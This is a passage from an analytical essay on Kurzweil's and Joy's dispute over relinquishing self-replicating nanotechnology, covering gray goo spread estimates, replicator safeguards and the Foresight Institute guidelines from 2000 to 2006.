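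One missing phrase is only slight evidence that Kurzweil had changed his mind, and he was still critical of regulators. Right after equating safety rules with relinquishment, he complained that American approval of new health technologies took five to ten years, and he claimed that each year's delay in treating heart disease led to a million American deaths. Heart disease kills fewer Americans than that each year, but his complaint holds with a smaller number. By his new definition, he was asking for less relinquishment in medicine.

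He could equate the two because every regulation forbids something. Under a speed limit, for example, drivers give up driving at a hundred miles an hour. But if that counts as relinquishment, nearly everyone favors it, including people who thought Joy's fears were science fiction, and the word no longer identifies a position in the dispute. The word was more useful in 2000, when it stood for two prohibitions that readers could examine and reject.

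Giving up a technology means refusing it however well its builder prepares, while regulating it means allowing it on set conditions. Drug approval is regulation, since a company that runs good trials has met the regulator's conditions and can expect approval. An army, however, cannot get permission to use blinding lasers no matter how carefully it tests them. Kurzweil's two rules about replicators were also refusals. A temporary moratorium starts as a refusal and usually ends as a set of conditions, as the biologists' pause on gene splicing did in the 1970s. Kurzweil expected that more such pauses might be necessary, though probably not for nanotechnology.

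In practice a refusal can need nearly as much administration as a regulation, because someone has to interpret it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, is meant to restrict only research that would "materially advance" superintelligence or undermine the checks on compliance. It exempts work on AI for particular applications that does not advance more general abilities. Whether a new training method materially advances superintelligence is a matter of judgment, and people may make a restricted discovery by accident. The draft therefore relies on a regulatory body with authority to decide, day by day, exactly which research is restricted. A researcher under this treaty would have trouble saying whether the world had given up superintelligence research or licensed it. The ban on undetectable fragments raises much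 less doubt, because it specifies a physical property that anyone can test with an X-ray machine.

The looser definition also left Kurzweil and Joy less to argue about. In the same chapter, Kurzweil reported a private email in which Joy said he had not meant complete prohibition. Joy suggested prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology, for example. He hoped scientists would adopt such rules voluntarily and apply them lightly, because rules that came after a catastrophe would probably be harsher. Kurzweil thought this reasonable, with two exceptions. By 2005 both men were giving the same example, and the remaining question was whether anyone could make such a prohibition work.

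### What a usable line requires

A line between permitted and forbidden work has to meet four conditions. People must be able to state it in advance, outsiders must be able to tell when someone has crossed it, most of the benefits must come from permitted work, and the people it burdens must accept it.

Kurzweil describes research as hundreds of harmless steps. If no single step looks dangerous, the line has to be stated in advance so that a laboratory knows which step not to take. Scharre and Lamberth compared arms control efforts from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and concluded that simple rules work best. "No gas" leaves soldiers little to argue about, while ambiguous limits tend to end in widespread use. Rules that define what is forbidden by its consequences are especially hard to apply, because the consequences come later. This problem arises in *The Closing Window* (2026),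 a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Nobody yet knows how to tell what an AI system will be able to do before its developers train it, or how to measure whether a particular system could set off catastrophically dangerous development. Kurzweil had come to a similar view of AI by 2024, when he wrote that it was "very difficult to usefully restrict development of any fundamental AI capability," partly because the idea of general intelligence is so broad.

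Narrow rules are harder to verify than broad ones because inspectors have to look more closely at what remains legal. In principle, inspectors could check a ban on all molecular manufacturing by looking for the equipment. Under Kurzweil's rules, the laboratories stay open and the equipment is legal, so inspectors would have to find out what each machine can do and where it gets its instructions. This closer inspection would also expose more of a company's legitimate secrets. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) borrows the term "distinguishability" from arms control research to describe how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. Distinguishability is high for warships, which look little like cargo ships, and low for many drones. According to the paper, it is also fairly low for large AI models that people adapt to many tasks, since the same data, algorithms and computing power serve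 both purposes. Computing power is the most promising of the three to check.

A narrow ban can fail when it forbids the use that makes a technology valuable. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to stop submarines from sinking merchant ships without warning. But a submarine that surfaces to give a warning loses its concealment, which is most of its value. Scharre and Lamberth recount that states held back at first, but stopped doing so once they learned in wartime how hard the rule was to follow. Armies that gave up blinding lasers lost much less, since they could still use lasers for everything else.

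States must also accept a ban, and Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the biggest influence on whether they will. They note that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective. They add that bans on useful weapons are possible, since states have sometimes held back out of horror or for fear that an enemy would retaliate in kind. Outside war, the people who agree to a rule may not be the ones who bear its consequences. Kurzweil described a moratorium on transplanting whole animal organs into humans, which an international organization of transplant surgeons adopted for fear that viruses from pigs or baboons would spread among people. Patients with failing hearts, kidneys and livers lost a chance to live as a result. Kurzweil cited a proposal by the ethicist Martine Rothblatt to replace the moratorium with guidelines and regulations, which would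 have allowed the transplants under certain conditions.

The rule Kurzweil took from the Foresight Institute easily met this last condition in 2000. Nobody could yet build a replicator, so nanotechnologists who promised not to build one gave up nothing. The promise would become a sacrifice only if someone found a good use for such a machine. By 2005 Kurzweil had thought of two such uses, planetary defense and the exploration of other solar systems.

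## Self-replication as the dividing line

Both of Kurzweil's rules forbid machines that copy themselves, so a laboratory that wants to obey them must know which machines count. The guidelines that the Foresight Institute published in June 2000 do not define a replicator, but the 2004 version does. Jacobstein (2006) kept that definition almost word for word in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* but changed the term from "self-replicating machine" to "autonomous replicator."

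### Two conditions

An autonomous replicator must contain machinery that can process materials and build another device like itself. It must also contain the design instructions for that device and a mechanism that reads them and directs the work.

Bacteria meet both conditions, with DNA as the instructions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that industry already depends on living replicators. Brewers use yeast, and in 1982 Eli Lilly began making human insulin in engineered bacteria. A computer-chip plant is not a replicator, even if it makes millions of identical chips, because it cannot build another chip plant. According to a passage in the book, this is why each generation of production lines costs more than the last.

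The two conditions cover much more than gray goo. Freitas and Merkle reprint a statement by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a policy group, that lists five capabilities gray goo would have to combine in one tiny package. It would need to move around, keep out chemicals and ultraviolet light with a shell, carry a blueprint and a computer to interpret it, break down whatever it found into simple feedstock, and turn the feedstock into new machines. The definition includes only carrying the blueprint and building new machines. On a literal reading, a desktop factory that could make every part of another desktop factory would be an autonomous replicator if its owner stored the blueprint in its memory, even if it could not move and ran only on purified chemicals from a bottle. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*,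 had already used a narrower category, "autonomous foraging replicators," which excludes the desktop factory because it does not forage.

Kurzweil's rules also differ from each other in what they prohibit. A device that eats leaves and receives its instructions by radio would break his rule against replication in a natural environment, but not his rule against machines that carry their own copying instructions. A device that carries its own blueprint but lives in a sealed tank on artificial feed would break the rule about instructions, but not the one about the environment. The 2004 definition fits the rule about instructions, while the danger Joy described has more to do with the environment.

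### How fast gray goo could spread

Kurzweil calculated how long one runaway nanobot (a robot of roughly molecular size) would need to turn all the living matter on Earth into copies of itself. He assumed that this matter contains 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, that each nanobot uses 10⁶ of them, and that a nanobot copies itself every 100 seconds.

- 10⁴⁵ ÷ 10⁶ = 10³⁹ nanobots to use up the carbon
- 2¹³⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10³⁹, so one nanobot needs about 130 doublings
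- 130 × 100 seconds = 13,000 seconds, or about 3.6 hours

Freitas put the carbon in living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or about 5.5 × 10⁴⁰ atoms, so Kurzweil's figure was too high by a factor of nearly 20,000. But fourteen doublings multiply the total by about 16,000, so correcting the mistake shortens the disaster by only about 24 minutes. Kurzweil was right that the result is not very sensitive to the inputs.

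The copying time matters much more, because every doubling depends on it. Kurzweil took the 100-second figure from Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex. Freitas started from Drexler's design for a mechanical arm, which would have about four million atoms and make a million molecular placements a second. Two such arms and a simple computer would contain at least 70 million atoms, and a machine of that size might copy itself in about 100 seconds. Kurzweil's nanobot, with its million carbon atoms, is smaller than one of the arms. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves, and they can digest only certain foods.

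Kurzweil expected the destruction to take longer than hours in practice. The machines could keep doubling at a steady rate only if each new one had material to consume within reach, and living matter is scattered over the planet. Machines in the middle of a stripped area would have nothing left to consume, so growth would depend on how quickly the edge moved outward. Nanobots are too small to travel fast, and he thought they would probably need weeks to circle the globe. Freitas similarly estimated that replicators drifting on the wind from a single site at 10 meters a second would take about a month to spread everywhere.

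Starting from many places removes most of that delay. Freitas calculated that 10,000 evenly spaced release sites would cut the spreading time to six hours. Kurzweil imagined an attack in which nanobots first spread unnoticed for several weeks, using only one carbon atom in 10¹⁵, and then multiplied everywhere at once. This second phase would be complete after about fifty doublings, or roughly 90 minutes.

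Kurzweil left heat out of these calculations, and Freitas's most restrictive limit comes from it. Building things gives off waste heat, and in a doubling population half of all the building happens in the last cycle. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that depends on the surface temperature. The shortest possible last cycle, t, is therefore

t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

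where E is the waste heat of that cycle, R is the Earth's radius, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, P is the power arriving as sunlight, and ε and σ are constants that describe how well a warm surface radiates. Freitas assumed that replicators would give off about 100 million joules for every kilogram they built. Goo that warmed the Earth by only 4°C would then need about 20 months to finish. If it let the surface reach the boiling point of water, the last cycle alone would still take about twelve days. Kurzweil's 100-second cycles would push the surface above 2,000 kelvins, and the biomass would burn before the machines could eat it.

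This rules out the 90-minute attack for any machine with the efficiency that Freitas assumed. But Drexler thought molecular machinery might in theory waste a thousandth as much energy, in which case the last cycle could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and he noted that plants, after eons of evolution, use about 38 million joules to capture each kilogram of carbon.

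Freitas found other limits on the damage replicators could do. Existing designs for nanomachines call for far more sulfur than living things contain, so collecting enough might make each copy take up to 41 times as long. Goo that worked slowly enough to escape heat sensors would need many years to do its damage, and plants would replace some of the loss in that time. He concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario he examined early enough for a defense, and recommended continuous infrared surveillance by satellite. He also wanted an immediate international moratorium on building foraging replicators, with an exception for software simulations.

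"Early enough" is the doubtful part. The deadline for saving people would come long before the biosphere was fully converted, because they would starve first. Half of all living matter would already be gone by the start of the last cycle. But Freitas's work makes gray goo look less like an explosion and more like a very bad plague, with months in which to fight it.

### The safeguards

Freitas thought a machine able to eat the biosphere was highly unlikely to arise solely by accident, because designing one would require close attention to many separate problems. The safeguards in the guidelines address a more ordinary accident, in which some replicators built for a good purpose escape. Each safeguard removes something an escaped replicator would need.

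In Merkle's broadcast architecture, the replicator has arms, tools and a receiver, but no design for itself. A central computer transmits the instructions one at a time, and the machines in range carry out each one until they have finished their copies. If some machines leak into the soil, they stop copying when someone notices the leak and the operator stops transmitting, or when they drift out of range, perhaps leaving copies half-built. Machines that leak but stay within range can keep copying for as long as the operator transmits. Jacobstein added that the computer should encrypt its instructions, which makes it harder for anyone else's transmitter to run the machines.

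Kurzweil considered the broadcast architecture an advantage of nanotechnology over biology, where he said it was impossible because cells carry their own code. But he also proposed introducing it into human cells by replacing each nucleus with a tiny computer that would supply the DNA codes under wireless control. Doctors could then switch off the unwanted copying that causes cancer.

A second design makes the machine depend on an artificial "vitamin," a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature and that the machine cannot make. The operator adds it to the vat, and every new copy uses some up. A replicator that escapes into a river can copy itself only until its reserve runs out. Unlike the broadcast design, this one works even if nobody notices the leak, but it depends on the designers being right that nothing in the river can replace the vitamin.

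Some replicators might still carry their own blueprints, and the guidelines require these to be encrypted to prevent the replicators from evolving. When a bacterium makes a mistake in copying its DNA, the altered gene often still works, and occasionally it works better. A factory that made a trillion replicators with one copying error in every billion would have a thousand mutants, and one of them might have lost its need for the vitamin. Encryption scrambles the blueprint so that a single wrong digit turns the whole text into nonsense when the machine decodes it, leaving the mutant without usable instructions and unable to reproduce. But a replicator that escapes without any error will copy itself perfectly, so encryption needs to be combined with another safeguard. The physicist Freeman Dyson liked the idea and asked whether living cells had evolved their own encryption to keep viruses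 from hijacking them.

Designers can also program each machine to stop at an expiry date, which deals with stray machines that nobody ever finds. For this to work, the date has to apply to the whole line of descent, since a population in which every new machine gets a fresh lifespan never dies out. The date also has to come soon, because if each machine copies itself every 100 seconds, one machine could leave nearly 70 billion descendants in an hour.

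These safeguards are much stronger in combination. If two of them each fail in one escape out of a million, and do so independently, both will fail in one out of a trillion. Freitas and Merkle identified 137 properties of a replicator's design, and Jacobstein treated each as a possible place for another control. Freitas and Merkle could therefore write that designers can make the chance of a malfunction as low as they like.

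The multiplication stops working when somebody wants the machine to escape. A saboteur who understands the design can remove all the safeguards together or build a machine without them. Kurzweil admitted that safeguards such as the broadcast architecture "can be defeated by a determined adversary or terrorist." Jacobstein conceded the same about embedded controls in general, although he expected attackers to have considerable difficulty defeating them. Joy feared both malicious individuals and laboratory accidents, and the safeguards address only the accidents.

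### Factories without replicators

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, that molecular manufacturing does not need replicators. This removed much of the reason for building them.

Their alternative resembles an assembly line. Rows of simple robot arms, fixed in place, join molecules into small parts, and other machines join those into larger and larger parts until the product is big enough for a person to pick up. One power supply, one computer and one stock of purified chemicals serve the entire factory, which, like a desktop printer, could not move itself. A free-roaming replicator would have to carry its own version of each inside a shell, and also find and digest its raw materials. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the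 paper, compares an arm removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

The Foresight Institute's *drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* traces Drexler's early emphasis on self-replication to a biological model in his first article on the subject, published in 1981. Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-replicating systems more than a decade earlier. If so, Joy and Kurzweil were arguing in 2000 about a design that specialists were already abandoning. Kurzweil was still describing it to Congress in 2003.

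The factory design helps Kurzweil's proposal more than it hurts it. On this account, nearly all the benefits would come from work that stays legal, and manufacturers would give up only a machine that was harder to build and worked less well. Phoenix and Drexler therefore thought governments could and should prohibit dangerous self-replicating nanomachines.

But they also thought the prohibition would miss the greater danger. Phoenix warned that efficient factories could produce powerful non-replicating weapons "in unprecedented quantity," which could lead to an arms race or a war. A ban on self-replication would allow such factories and everything they make. Drexler called gray goo an "obsolete distraction" from what people might choose to do with the technology. Freitas and Merkle suggested regulating each product according to its risk, which is sensible but less simple than drawing a single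 line.

This whole argument concerns designs on paper. The claim that factories would be simpler than replicators is convincing, because a replicator needs everything the factory arm needs and several other things. The further claim that nobody would therefore have a reason to build replicators is weaker, because it covers only manufacturing.

### Kurzweil's exceptions

In 2005 Kurzweil made two exceptions to the rule against replication in a natural environment. The first was for nanobots spread through the environment, which would have to protect the planet against hostile replicators, much as an immune system protects a body. He expected that these defenders would eventually need to copy themselves. The second was for probes that would explore other planetary systems. He also predicted that self-replication was "likely to find extensive military applications."

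Freitas disputed the need for defenders that replicate. In a reply that Kurzweil printed, he proposed a surveillance system backed by factories, placed in advance, that would make non-replicating defenders when a threat appeared. His 2000 paper calculates that defenders can hold a hostile population steady if their total mass is at least the replicators' mass multiplied by the time needed to disable one and divided by the time one needs to copy itself. If a defender takes 10 seconds to disable a machine that copies itself in 100, defenders with one-tenth of the replicators' mass are enough. At that copying speed, a delay of 17 minutes allows ten more doublings and so requires about a thousand times as many defenders.

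Freitas worked through one fast case, a "gray dust" of airborne replicators that live on sunlight and take carbon from the air. Starting from a single machine, the dust could go from blocking 1 percent of sunlight to blocking nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. The machines would then shade one another and their growth would level off. He calculated that defensive machines released from a million sites, 88 kilograms at each, could spread a very fine mesh net around the Earth and sweep the atmosphere in about a day. This would take 88,000 tons of non-replicating equipment, a large but not unreasonable stockpile.

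Kurzweil agreed that such a system would be enough in the early stages, but thought it would fail once strong AI had merged with nanotechnology and the environment held too many kinds of machines for defenses prepared in advance. He gave no figures for this. Freitas did give figures, although his system works only against a kind of dust he had already imagined. For the period that anyone in 2005 could usefully plan for, Freitas has the stronger argument, and on his view the rule doesn't need its first exception.

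If Kurzweil is right about the later period, very little of his original rule remains. A planetary immune system would put replicators everywhere in the natural environment, permanently. They might still comply with his rule about instructions by receiving them from a transmitter, and Jacobstein also thought that replicators without full autonomy might help monitor the environment and respond to attacks. But Jacobstein warned that skilled attackers could turn such a system against itself, as in an autoimmune disease. Joy, who had rejected shields in his essay, called this kind of shield "outlandishly dangerous" in late 2000.

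The space probes are easier to accommodate, because a rule could apply only to the Earth and its surroundings. They do conflict with Kurzweil's other rule, to which he listed no exceptions, because a probe that copied itself near another star would have to carry its own instructions. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so the probe could not wait for instructions from Earth.

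Military use is the most serious problem of the three. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology held that gray goo had essentially no military value, which seems to contradict Kurzweil's forecast, but they were probably thinking of different machines. Gray goo would also destroy the country that released it, whereas an army could deliver a few replicators that stop on a set date, or when their owner stops transmitting, and let them multiply on the spot. The safeguards that make replicators safer to own would therefore also make them more attractive as weapons.

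A rule with these exceptions can still prevent accidents and forbid private experiments, but it would no longer commit everyone to leaving a certain machine unbuilt. Governments would decide who may build it, and laboratories working on defense would have the knowledge and equipment for an attack.

### What has been built

By late 2026 no laboratory had publicly demonstrated a molecular assembler, let alone a nanomachine that copies itself in the wild, so nanotechnologists still gave up nothing by promising not to build replicators. Joy had forecast assemblers within twenty years, and that period has passed. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the world would need to put defenses against nanotechnology in place in the late 2010s, but there has been nothing for them to defend against. He also expected nanotechnology to become ubiquitous in two to three decades, a forecast that still has some years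 to run.

Self-replicating machines exist only as parts and partial cases. Physicists have been able to position single atoms with a microscope since 1989. In 2017 chemists in Manchester made a molecule with an arm that moves a smaller molecule between two reaction sites, which they control by adding chemicals in a certain order. Hobbyists use a 3D printer called RepRap that prints many of its own plastic parts, but a person has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. In a conference abstract from around 2003, Freitas and Merkle mentioned several new types of physical replicator that had recently run in laboratories. Such demonstrations have generally used robots that join modules made beforehand by people.

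The hardest case for the definition comes from biology. Kriegman and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, took cells from early frog embryos and let them form clusters of about 3,000 cells, covered with tiny beating hairs that made them swim. In a dish with thousands of loose frog cells, the swimming clusters pushed the loose cells into piles, and over several days the larger piles grew hairs and began to swim too. Some of these offspring then gathered piles of their own. The process usually died out after a generation or two. A computer search for a better parent shape produced one resembling Pac-Man, and the best run lasted four generations.

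These clusters made copies of themselves, but it is hard to say whether they meet the two conditions. A parent assembles its offspring only by pushing together living cells that are already complete. Whether it has "sufficient" machinery to build a device like itself therefore depends on how finished the supplied parts may be, and the definition sets no limit. Whether the clusters meet the condition about instructions is even less clear. Every cell contains frog DNA, which directs it to stick to its neighbors and grow hairs, but the offspring gets that DNA from the loose cells and not from the parent. No part of the parent contains a plan for making a cluster. On a strict reading the clusters fail both conditions, and on a generous one they pass the first and perhaps the second.

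The clusters' self-replication matters very little for safety, because they stop multiplying as soon as the researchers stop adding loose cells. Dependence on those cells limits replication just as dependence on an artificial vitamin would, though nobody chose it as a safeguard. An inspector would learn more by asking what a machine needs from its keepers than by asking whether it replicates. Freitas and Merkle's list of properties includes the share of its own components that a system can make, which runs from almost nothing for a robot that snaps modules together to nearly everything for a bacterium. A rule based on that share would have to set a threshold and specify which raw materials count as natural, since a machine that makes all its own parts from a bottled chemical is much less dangerous than one that makes most of them from grass.

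## What the Foresight guidelines required

The Foresight guidelines set no such threshold. They consist of one firm rule about replicators and a larger number of recommendations, and their drafters left the details to later versions. The guidelines were the main example Kurzweil could give of fine-grained relinquishment in practice, so his case depends partly on what developers were supposed to do under them and whether any agreed to do it.

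### The workshop and Joy's suggestion

The Foresight Institute names twelve participants in the Monterey workshop of February 1999. Besides Drexler and Merkle, they included Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, who wrote most of the later versions of the guidelines, and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor. The participants wanted organizations sponsoring molecular nanotechnology research to adopt the guidelines. They also hoped to teach researchers about the risks and eventually to produce something useful to policymakers.

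Another aim was to prevent clumsier rules. Reynolds, in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), observed that Congress tends to learn about new technologies through overheated media coverage and then legislate too fast. He thought guidelines written in advance could protect against this by giving hurried legislators some careful thinking to draw on.

The drafters modeled the guidelines on earlier rules for gene splicing. In the mid-1970s, biologists paused some of their gene-splicing experiments and met at Asilomar in California to work out precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then turned these into rules for the research it funded. Private companies did not have to comply, but many submitted their experiments for review anyway, and the NIH relaxed the rules as the early fears faded. This approach succeeded, but the biologists had two advantages that the nanotechnologists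 lacked. They were already doing the experiments in question, and the NIH could withhold funding from anyone who ignored the rules.

Drafts circulated for more than a year. Merkle attached one to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, and Jacobstein presented the guidelines at Stanford the following January. The participants were still debating whether the text was ready for wide publication when *Wired* published Joy's essay. The essay probably helped settle the question, since the first public version came out about two months later.

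Joy commented on the draft in between, at a members' weekend called "Confronting Singularity" that the institute held in Palo Alto on May 19–21, 2000. The program, the Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), lists a group exercise on whether to embrace technological advances or relinquish some of them. The organizers tentatively listed Joy as the leader of a session on whether people who debug the code of a human-level AI should take the Hippocratic oath. He took part in Jacobstein's session on the guidelines, where he made his suggestion about compulsory insurance.

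Jacobstein used the suggestion, but the published text is much weaker. It mentions only that "discounts on insurance policies" could reward organizations that certify their compliance, and it doesn't require anyone to buy insurance. Joy later hoped that high premiums would shut down dangerous projects, but under the guidelines a careless developer could pay the full price or go uninsured.

### The text of June 2000

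Version 3.7, the first public version, has 21 items in three lists, and one item, on built-in safety mechanisms, appears twice. Only two items contain the word "must." One makes people who misuse the technology legally liable. The other is the rule Kurzweil borrowed: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

This rule concerns what a machine can do, wherever its owner keeps it. A laboratory that built a leaf-eating replicator would break the rule even if the machine never left a sealed tank. But it could build any number of replicators that needed an ingredient not found in nature. The drafters did not define a "natural, uncontrolled environment," and some cases are unclear. A patient's body, for example, is natural, but doctors partly control it. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped with the drafting, thought that medical devices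 should not copy themselves inside the body at all, though a developer could not have learned this from the guidelines. They wanted factories to make the devices and doctors to inject them, and they doubted that American drug regulators would approve anything else.

The drafters were less strict about evolution. Evolution within a self-replicating manufacturing system "is discouraged," as is mutation outside sealed laboratories. The mild wording is surprising because mutation could undo the vitamin safeguard. The drafters may not have wanted to lose a method of design. At the Palo Alto weekend, a session on complex systems considered using evolution to produce machines too complicated for engineers to specify. The drafters also wrote that replicated information "should" be free of errors, which would leave no variation for evolution to act on, but this too is a recommendation rather than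 a requirement.

Most of the other technical items are recommendations of the same strength. Developers should encrypt blueprints, keep audit trails of replication, make replicating systems traceable, guard their designs against leaks, and build in safeguards such as the broadcast architecture. Another listed safeguard is to route control signals through the whole device so that a removed part will not work by itself.

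The remaining rules concern access. Suppliers should restrict the tools for developing molecular manufacturing, "whenever possible," to responsible parties who have agreed to use the guidelines. The products should be available to everyone unless they threaten global security. For example, a town could buy a molecularly manufactured water filter without agreeing to the guidelines, but a laboratory would have to agree to them before buying the machine that makes the filter.

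The guidelines come closest to Joy's position in restricting sales to those who have accepted them, since he also wanted to limit who received dangerous knowledge and equipment. The restriction depends on the first developer having accepted the guidelines, because otherwise there is nobody to apply it.

On paper, these rules were strict for their time. Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious," but added that people could relax them later. Freitas and Merkle noted that the rules seemed considerably more restrictive than the statement of principles that leading biotechnology companies subscribed to. Unlike the nanotechnologists, those companies were already working with things that reproduced.

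### The checklists of 2004

Version 4 of the guidelines, from October 2004, changed both their contents and their format. Jacobstein turned them into three checklists because companies and government agencies already used self-assessment in their quality programs. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. The checklists for professionals and for industry had eight items each, for a maximum of 40 points, and the one for governments had eleven, for a maximum of 55.

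| Subject | June 2000 | October 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicators in manufacturing | Permitted with safeguards | None |
| Other replicators | Permitted with safeguards | Only in "approved and controlled circumstances" |
| Replication in nature | Designs must rule it out | Designs rule it out (one industry item of eight) |
| Evolution | Discouraged | Designs rule it out |
| Development tools | Only for those who accept the guidelines, where possible | The same for self-replicating tools; other manufacturing systems open to all unless they pose a specific risk |

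The first change followed from Drexler and Phoenix's argument that factories do not need replicators. It made the rule much stricter, since a manufacturer could no longer comply by adding safeguards to a replicator. The guidelines now ruled out evolution, which they had previously only discouraged. The exception for "approved" uses is harder to judge because Jacobstein did not say who would approve them.

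The checklist format, however, weakened the prohibitions, because a company could make up for breaking one by scoring well on other items. A company that scored 5 on seven items and 0 on keeping its replicators from copying themselves in nature would get 35 points out of 40, which looks like a good result. Jacobstein set no passing mark and wrote that precise scoring was not necessary. It is also unclear what a 3 would mean on the replication item, since a machine either can copy itself in a river or can't. Scores suit matters of degree, such as how thoroughly a company has studied the toxicity of its materials.

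Version 4 also relaxed the rule about tools. In 2000 the drafters had wanted to restrict all tools for developing molecular manufacturing. The 2004 version restricted only self-replicating tools and left factories without replicators open to anyone unless they posed a specific risk. It was therefore stricter about gray goo but looser about factory-made weapons, which Phoenix and Drexler considered the greater danger.

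The guidelines were also worded inconsistently. Under their definition, a machine without its own copying instructions is not self-replicating. Yet an item on the industry checklist allows "self-replicating machines" that depend on outside information, which the definition rules out.

Martine Rothblatt, whose alternative to the transplant moratorium Kurzweil had cited, tried to reduce the checklists to a series of questions. In Rothblatt's flowchart, a technology that does not replicate is acceptable if it is healthy for workers and the public and does not threaten national security. A technology that replicates is banned unless it does so inside a controlled environment and its owner can audit where the machines have been and what they have done. Even then, only an ethical party may operate it, which Rothblatt took to mean someone with a perfect score.

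This is easier to apply than the original, and requiring a perfect score solves the problem of the 35-point company. But it also changes the rule, because Rothblatt asked where replication takes place and the original test in the guidelines covers where it could take place. The leaf-eating machine in the sealed tank passes Rothblatt's second question but fails the original test. The original test is better for preventing accidents, because the machine could escape if the tank leaked.

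Rothblatt objected that the guidelines called for regulation that was both minimal and specific, although in Rothblatt's experience as an attorney, specific regulations grow very long. Rothblatt also complained that the guidelines described self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely but devoted nearly half of their text to it. That proportion is about right, since 12 of the 27 checklist items mention self-replication. But this second complaint is weaker, because prohibiting something unnecessary burdens honest developers very little, and the drafters worried more about the consequences of replication than its likelihood.

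Version 4 recommended protecting workers who handle carbon nanotubes from inhaling them, and studying the toxicity of nanomaterials as quickly as possible. This advice, which was unrelated to replicators, was the most practical addition for companies of the time. The June 2000 text had been about molecular nanotechnology, which nobody could sell yet.

### Version 6 and what its author admitted

Jacobstein lists both Joy and Kurzweil among the dozen or so people whose comments on the guidelines, or on the risks behind them, he used in writing the next revision, version 5, in 2005. The Foresight Institute released version 6, still marked as a draft, on the morning of April 6, 2006. That same morning, David Forrest, whose argument about liability Joy had quoted in *Wired*, spoke at a US Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology.

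Jacobstein now divided the field into nanoscale materials, productive nanosystems and replicators. Nanoscale materials, such as nanotubes, were already on sale, and their main danger was that people might inhale them or absorb them through the skin. He expected updated workplace, medical and environmental regulations to handle this. Productive nanosystems would be molecular-scale systems that make other materials and devices. They might take more than a decade to develop, and the chief danger would be what people made with them. The term matched a project the institute had started the year before with the research organization Battelle. According to *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005), a foundation gave $250,000 to begin planning how to develop such systems. Jacobstein divided replicators into autonomous and non-autonomous ones.

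Separating materials from the rest made clear that the rule about replicators did not apply to companies selling nanotubes, but it did not weaken the rule. Dividing replicators into autonomous and non-autonomous ones had more effect. In 2004 Jacobstein wrote that the responsible path for molecular manufacturing "makes no use of self-replicating components." The corresponding sentence of 2006 excludes only autonomous replicators. He suggested that non-autonomous ones, under many layers of control, might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security.

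Giving a name to machines that copy themselves on instructions from outside removed the inconsistency in version 4. It also gave developers a class of replicators they could openly plan to build. The guidelines' emphasis had moved from Kurzweil's first rule, about where a machine can copy itself, to his second, about whether it carries its own instructions.

Jacobstein also became more confident about voluntary rules. In version 4 he wrote that professional norms, or "soft law," might in some instances be as effective as legislation. In version 6 he called them "at least as effective" at preventing unsafe practices. He does not seem to have had new evidence, since the NIH rules were the only detailed precedent in either version. He still described good judgment among researchers as an imperfect first line of defense, and he did not dismiss legislation.

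He was franker about the guidelines' reception. The original goal was for research organizations to adopt them, but explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult." He also thought that few of the people who had helped with the text agreed with all of it, but he believed the guidelines had succeeded in starting a discussion.

One passage in the guidelines stayed almost the same from 2000 to 2006. It says that they must eventually become specific enough to support a legally enforceable framework, and it lists inspections and penalties that later versions might include. Reynolds had accurately described the early text as "guidelines for formulating regulations," but nobody had formulated those regulations by 2006.

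### Who adopted them

Zyvex, a company that hoped to build a limited kind of assembler, became the guidelines' first corporate supporter in June 2000, as soon as they appeared. Its support was not very independent, because it employed both Merkle and Freitas, and by 2003 Kurzweil was on its board. Its chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, expected professional ethics to lead other developers to follow the guidelines too. In the Foresight Institute's announcement, he also urged grant-making agencies, "even military ones," to require a pledge to follow them before funding advanced nanotechnology.

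Von Ehr's second idea was better because it would have put the same kind of financial pressure behind the guidelines as behind the NIH rules. No funder seems to have adopted it. *Nanotech safety guidelines released* mentions that the institute posted instructions for endorsing the guidelines, but Freitas and Merkle name only Zyvex as a corporate supporter in their 2004 account.

The guidelines came closest to official use in Congress. Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the institute's president, testified to the House Committee on Science in April 2003 and then advised on amendments to the nanotechnology bill. The House version called for a National Academy of Sciences study of whether safe nanotechnology needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies." The study's topics were to include self-replicating machines, their release into nature, the distribution of molecular manufacturing tools, and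 encryption, all subjects of the guidelines. The House passed the bill overwhelmingly on May 7.

Freitas and Merkle regretted that the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. They were too pessimistic, because the law also kept a study of responsible development. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) records a workshop held for that study in March 2005. Even so, Congress had used the guidelines as a list of questions to investigate and did not ask anyone to follow them.

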